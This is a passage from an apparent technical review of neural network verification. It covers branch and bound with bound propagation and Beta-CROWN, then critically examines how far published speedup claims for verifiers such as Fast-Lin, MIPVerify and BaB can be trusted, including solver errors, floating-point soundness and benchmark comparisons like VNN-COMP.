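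Bound propagation can make branch and bound incomplete because it ignores some of the constraints that splitting adds. In the earlier two-neuron network, a = ReLU(s), b = ReLU(−s), s is between −4 and 4, and the output is y = a − b. The minimum of y is −4, so y > −5 holds. In the case where both neurons are active, a = s and b = −s, so y = 2s. Substituting back to the inputs gives a lower bound of −8, because bound propagation ignores the case's requirement that s ≥ 0 and −s ≥ 0. This bound is too low to prove y > −5, and no ReLU is left to split, so the verifier can't decide. A linear program includes both constraints, which force s = 0, and returns y = 0. Xu and colleagues proved that solving linear programs in such cases is enough to restore completeness, so their verifier uses them only there.

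They compared the verifier with BaBSR on three CIFAR-10 networks, with an hour per query. The hard queries here are those that had been hardest for BaBSR.

| Network | BaBSR: time, branches, timeouts | Xu and colleagues: time, branches, timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Base, easy queries | 523 s, 585, 0% | 12 s, 2,589, 0% |
| Base, hard queries | 2,875 s, 1,843, 35.2% | 634 s, 96,755, 13.0% |
| Wide | 3,326 s, 455, 50.3% | 375 s, 53,481, 8.5% |
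| Deep | 2,855 s, 365, 54.0% | 82 s, 1,439, 1.6% |

In 2018, Bunel and colleagues had outperformed Reluplex on the aircraft networks by solving fewer subproblems that each took more computation. The new verifier did better by solving many quick ones. On the hard queries, it examined over 50 times as many branches in less than a quarter of the time. Another method from 2020, which used Lagrangian decomposition on graphics processors, was about as fast on the base network but slower on the other two. Some queries still timed out, so completeness did not yet guarantee an answer in practice.

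Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for most of the remaining linear programs. For every split, they add a multiplier β ≥ 0 to the bound. In the example, s ≥ 0 in the case where both neurons are active, so subtracting βs from 2s can only lower it:

y ≥ 2s − βs.

This gives the old bound of −8 when β = 0, and the exact answer when β = 2, because the right side is then 0 for every s. The program adjusts β and the slopes α together by gradient steps, and any value of β it reaches gives a sound bound. Wang and colleagues report that this made verification up to about 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

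Their method is a complete verifier if it runs to the end. If the user stops it early, the lowest bound among the unfinished parts is still valid, so it also works as an incomplete verifier whose results improve the longer it runs. When stopped early, it proved more images robust than a leading semidefinite verifier in about a thousandth of the time.

α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines these techniques, won the 2021 verification competition. Its 2026 results on the ACAS Xu networks show that it is still among the strongest tools.

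## How far can the reported speedups be trusted?

Researchers who introduce a new verifier usually report how many times faster it is than an older tool, most often Reluplex or a linear programming solver. The speedup depends on the networks and computers used, and on whether both tools had to answer the same question. The table lists the main claims from the earlier sections.

| Reported speedup | Who ran the older tool | Processor cores | Networks | Same question? |
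|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin: over 10,000 times, against Reluplex | Weng and colleagues | one for each tool | MNIST, 2 or 3 layers of 20 | no, a lower bound against an exact value |
| Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip: 33 to 14,000 times, against linear programs | Weng and colleagues | one for each tool | MNIST, 2 or 3 layers of 20 or 1,024 | nearly, both give lower bounds |
| MIPVerify: 100 to 1,000 times, against Reluplex | nobody, the times came from the Fast-Lin paper | eight for MIPVerify, one for Reluplex | MNIST, 2 or 3 layers of 20 | yes |
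| BaBSB: about 100 times, against Reluplex | Bunel and colleagues | one for each tool | ACAS Xu | yes |
| ReluVal: 200 times on average, against Reluplex | Wang and colleagues | several for ReluVal | ACAS Xu | yes |
| Neurify: 5,000 times, against Reluplex | Wang and colleagues | several for Neurify | ACAS Xu | yes |

The ACAS Xu claims are based on comparing tools on the same verification questions. However, the average speedups for ReluVal and Neurify are much larger than their gains in total time, and BaBSB used a faster linear programming library than Reluplex. The two claims about MNIST networks need closer examination.

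### A factor of 10,000 for a weaker answer

Fast-Lin computes a radius within which no adversarial example exists, while Reluplex finds the exact distance to the nearest one. Weng and colleagues ran both tools on two networks with three ways of choosing the wrong label. In these six tests, the exact distance was on average 2.2 to 3.4 times Fast-Lin's radius.

For example, an image with the average values for the two-layer network and a random wrong label has a certified radius of 0.031 and an exact distance of 0.078. At ε = 0.02, both tools can prove that the image is robust, and Fast-Lin is far faster. At ε = 0.05, the image is still robust, but only Reluplex can prove it. At ε = 0.1, the image is not robust, and only Reluplex can establish that. In the last two cases, Fast-Lin returns "unknown" after a few milliseconds, so the ratio of Reluplex's time to Fast-Lin's is not a useful measure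 of speedup.

The factor of 10,000 is also close to the smallest of the six speedups calculated from Weng and colleagues' running times, which range from about 11,700, for a random wrong label on the two-layer network, to almost seven million, for the least likely label on the three-layer network. The two methods' running times grow so differently with depth that no single factor can describe the speedup.

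The comparison with linear programs is fairer, because both methods produce a safe radius and both ran on a single core. But the top speedup of 14,000 again comes from a toy network, the one with three layers of 20 neurons, with distance measured as the total change over all pixels (ℓ1). Fast-Lin took 5.56 milliseconds there, while the slower of two linear programming methods, which solves programs for every neuron in every layer, took 82 seconds. The faster linear programming method solves programs only for the output and takes the remaining bounds from Fast-Lin. It took 1.47 seconds, which reduces the speedup to about 260. Fast-Lin's radius was 8% smaller than the faster linear programming method's and 20% smaller than the slower one's.

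On the networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the speedups for ℓ∞ distance were between 42-fold and 172-fold when the test considered one fixed wrong label. They were much higher for Euclidean distance, up to about 3,300-fold, but Euclidean distance makes the input constraint quadratic, so the older method needs a different and usually slower kind of solver than it uses for linear programs.

Even for the same network and distance, the speedup can depend on how many wrong labels are checked. On the three-layer network, Fast-Lin was 47 times as fast as linear programming for one randomly chosen wrong label and 248 times as fast for all wrong labels together, because linear programming needs a separate program for each label while Fast-Lin bounds all the outputs at once. For large networks under ℓ∞ distance, a factor of roughly 50 to 250 is therefore a better guide to Fast-Lin's speedup over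 linear programming than the 14,000 in the abstract.

### MIPVerify's borrowed times

Tjeng and colleagues compared MIPVerify with Reluplex on the same two small networks. Both tools compute exact distances, so this comparison avoids the main problem with Fast-Lin's speedup factor. But Tjeng and colleagues copied Reluplex's average times from the Fast-Lin paper instead of running it themselves. Those times came from one core of a 2.0 GHz processor, while MIPVerify ran on a virtual machine with eight cores at 2.2 GHz.

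MIPVerify seems to have used all eight cores for one image at a time. On the MNIST network with 4.38% adversarial error, it averaged 3.52 seconds per image. At that rate, 10,000 images take 9.8 hours, which matches the ten hours Tjeng and colleagues report for the whole test set on eight cores. If the search used the cores perfectly, the extra cores could account for a factor of about eight in the reported speedup of 100 to 1,000, leaving a speedup of roughly 12 to 125.

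MIPVerify also had a faster optimizer. It used Gurobi, while Reluplex builds on the free solver GLPK, and MIPVerify was about ten times slower with GLPK. Dividing the speedup by ten once more would leave a factor of only 1.2 to 12. That estimate is too pessimistic, because part of Gurobi's speed advantage may come from using several cores, which the calculation would then count twice. The two optimizers were also compared on a different network. Still, the estimate shows that the hardware and the optimizer could explain most of the reported speedup.

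A user with a Gurobi licence and an eight-core computer gets the full benefit whether the speedup comes from the method or from the solver and hardware. The source of the speedup matters to a researcher who wants to know whether mixed-integer programming is a better method than Reluplex's repairs and splits. On that question, the experiments that changed one component at a time are much stronger evidence than the headline speedup.

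### Different winners on different test sets

*Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) ran four published verifiers on the same queries, a direct comparison that almost nobody had made before. This was the first version of the paper that later introduced BaBSB. Each solver had one core, two hours and 20 GB of memory per query. BaB here is the simple version, which always halves the widest input range, and the Gurobi column shows results for a mixed-integer encoding with bounds from Planet's relaxation.

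| Test set | Queries | Reluplex | Planet | Gurobi | BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 188 | 80% | 46% | 49% | 84% |
| Vehicle collisions | 500 | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Twin streams | 81 | 53% | 63% | 65% | 28% |

BaB solved the most queries on the aircraft networks and the fewest on the twin streams. On the vehicle collisions, which Ehlers had published together with Planet, Planet was the fastest solver for 354 of the 500 queries and BaB for none. Planet averaged 0.18 seconds on true properties in that set and BaB averaged 29, so Planet was about 160 times as fast. But on true properties of the aircraft networks, BaB was more than three times as fast as Planet. Someone who tested only one of these sets could have published a large speedup for either solver, depending on the set.

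Bunel and colleagues built the twin streams to find out what makes a query hard. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network with the same weights and inputs, subtracts one copy's output from the other's, and adds a positive constant. The output always equals that constant, so the property being checked, that the output is positive, is always true. More inputs slowed BaB down sharply but had little effect on Planet or Gurobi, whereas extra layers hurt Planet and Gurobi more. A smaller constant made the queries harder mainly for BaB. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that these networks, which have random weights, may not represent real ones. In a later version, they used small networks trained to tell odd from even digits, and no method solved more than half of those queries.

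Time limits distort the averages too. Bunel and colleagues counted every timeout as 7,200 seconds, the full limit. Planet found no counterexample on the aircraft networks, so its average for false properties is 7,200 seconds, compared with 128 seconds for BaB. The ratio of 56 depends on the choice of limit as much as on Planet's performance, and a longer limit would have raised it.

### Rewriting every tool in one language

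Some of these differences come from how the methods were programmed rather than from the methods themselves. One way to reduce them is to reimplement all the methods in the same language, as the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (first version 2019) did in Julia. The survey compares the new implementations on a common set of benchmark problems, and every implementation takes the same description of a network, an input region and a set of acceptable outputs.

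The original tools produce different kinds of results. Some look for a counterexample, some compute the largest safe distance, and others compute a set that contains every possible output. The survey's implementations translate each result into "holds", "violated" or "unknown". However, an incomplete method may return "violated" when its enclosing set extends beyond the acceptable outputs, even if all the network's actual outputs are acceptable. Most other researchers would call that result "unknown", so counts of "violated" are not comparable between methods unless a counterexample accompanies each one.

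The survey's programs are meant for teaching, and several differ from the tools whose names they carry. Its simplified Planet is one example, and its version of BaB departs further from the original:

- It bounds the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic, where Bunel and colleagues solved linear programs.
- It tests only three points in each box (the centre and two opposite corners), where they sampled at random.
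- It narrows down both the smallest and the largest output to a fixed precision, although a verifier can stop as soon as a lower bound is above zero.

A poor time for this program would therefore be weak evidence about the speed of the BaB that outperformed Reluplex. Reimplementation is most useful for explaining how methods are related and for testing an idea separately from its engineering. It cannot show how fast a published tool is, because the tool's speed may come partly from years of tuning, and it cannot reveal mistakes in the original code.

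### Fast answers that are wrong

When Bunel and colleagues ran the published tools side by side, some of the answers contradicted each other. Reluplex reported that the property was true for three of the vehicle collision queries, but the other solvers found counterexamples, and Reluplex's own code for evaluating a network confirmed them. Reluplex's developers traced the errors to numerical instability.

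Without the other tools, these three answers would have counted as successful proofs. Reluplex also made the opposite mistake on 17 of the twin-stream networks, returning counterexamples to properties that are true by construction. The comparison revealed a memory fault in Planet, which Ehlers repaired before the final runs.

Gurobi also returned invalid counterexamples, which Bunel and colleagues traced to the form of the query in the later version of their paper. They tested four mixed-integer encodings on the 500 vehicle collision queries. Three only tested whether any input makes the output zero or less, so Gurobi could stop at a solution where the output was exactly zero. Because the encoding contains large constants, a tiny rounding error is enough to make such a solution invalid. The fourth had Gurobi minimize the output and stop the search only at a negative value, and it gave correct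 results on all 500 queries. A mathematically correct encoding can therefore still give wrong answers because of numerical errors in the solver.

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still prove a property that fails when the network runs in floating point. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts the same number. In exact arithmetic the output equals the input, so for inputs between 1 and 2 it is always above 0.5. But in the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the addition rounds back to 100,000,000 and the output is 0, which violates the proven property. Real networks seldom contain such extreme numbers, but smaller rounding errors matter when a property holds by a very narrow margin. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that floating-point error can invalidate a proof.

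Many comparisons do not account for floating-point rounding errors. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* describes all the methods it covers as sound but explicitly excludes their behaviour under floating-point arithmetic. ReluVal and DeepPoly do extra computation to round their bounds outwards, so a tool that skips this step may be faster partly because it guarantees less.

König (2025) notes in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that even leading verifiers still sometimes give different results for the same query, and that the right answer is generally not known in advance.

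### Common tests, but no overall winner

According to König's doctoral thesis, researchers typically evaluated verifiers on a few benchmarks, often created only to test the method at hand, and it was often unclear how they had chosen the older tools for comparison. As a result, several methods could claim to be the state of the art without anyone having compared them directly.

The verification competition VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, was the field's main answer to this problem. It runs many tools on shared queries, rather than relying on each group's own experiments, and scores each tool by how many queries it solves and how fast. The 2022 edition had 12 tools and 12 benchmarks, six of which tested the robustness of image classifiers. Participants propose the benchmarks, so no single group chooses all the problems, but developers see the benchmarks in advance and can tune their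 tools for them. König adds that a ranking by total score makes one tool look best everywhere and does not show whether a lower-ranked tool solves queries that the winner cannot.

König tested eight complete verifiers on 79 networks from the research literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. Five of the verifiers run on CPUs (BaBSB, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet) and three on GPUs (BaDNB, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB). König left out Reluplex and Planet because newer tools had superseded them. The tests used 100 images per network, and the main analysis used ε = 0.012. All tools ran with their default settings, to match how someone without the expertise to tune them would use them. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

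These are the results for ReLU networks without max-pooling:

| Tools | Images | Queries | Solved by at least one tool | Solved by every tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five on ordinary processors | MNIST | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| Five on ordinary processors | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| Three on graphics processors | MNIST | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| Three on graphics processors | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

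König concludes that the best verifiers complement each other and that none consistently dominates. One weak tool is enough to make the last column small, so König also measured each tool's marginal contribution (the number of queries that only this tool can solve) and its Shapley value, which divides the credit when several tools solve the same query. The same pattern appeared in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks but each solved many queries that the other could not.

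A query also counts as "solved" if the tool either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. On MNIST, 2,180 of the 2,308 queries solved on graphics processors were proofs of robustness. On CIFAR-10, only 102 of the 2,364 were proofs. The rest were counterexamples, many of which an ordinary attack might also have found. A tool could therefore score highly on the CIFAR-10 networks with almost no proofs.

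Comparing the two groups of tools by speed is even harder. A verifier on a graphics processor uses the whole device for one query, while a machine with many ordinary cores can run a separate query on each. The graphics processor may finish a single query sooner, but it usually costs more to run, and the other machine could still finish a long list of queries for less money. König therefore analysed the groups separately as well as together. The same caution applies to the large speedups researchers have reported since 2020 for bound propagation on graphics processors.

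König's assessment is much broader than the experiments behind the early speedups, but it covers only image classifiers and ℓ∞ balls. It includes no aircraft networks, so it cannot show which of these tools is best for the kind of property Reluplex was built to prove.
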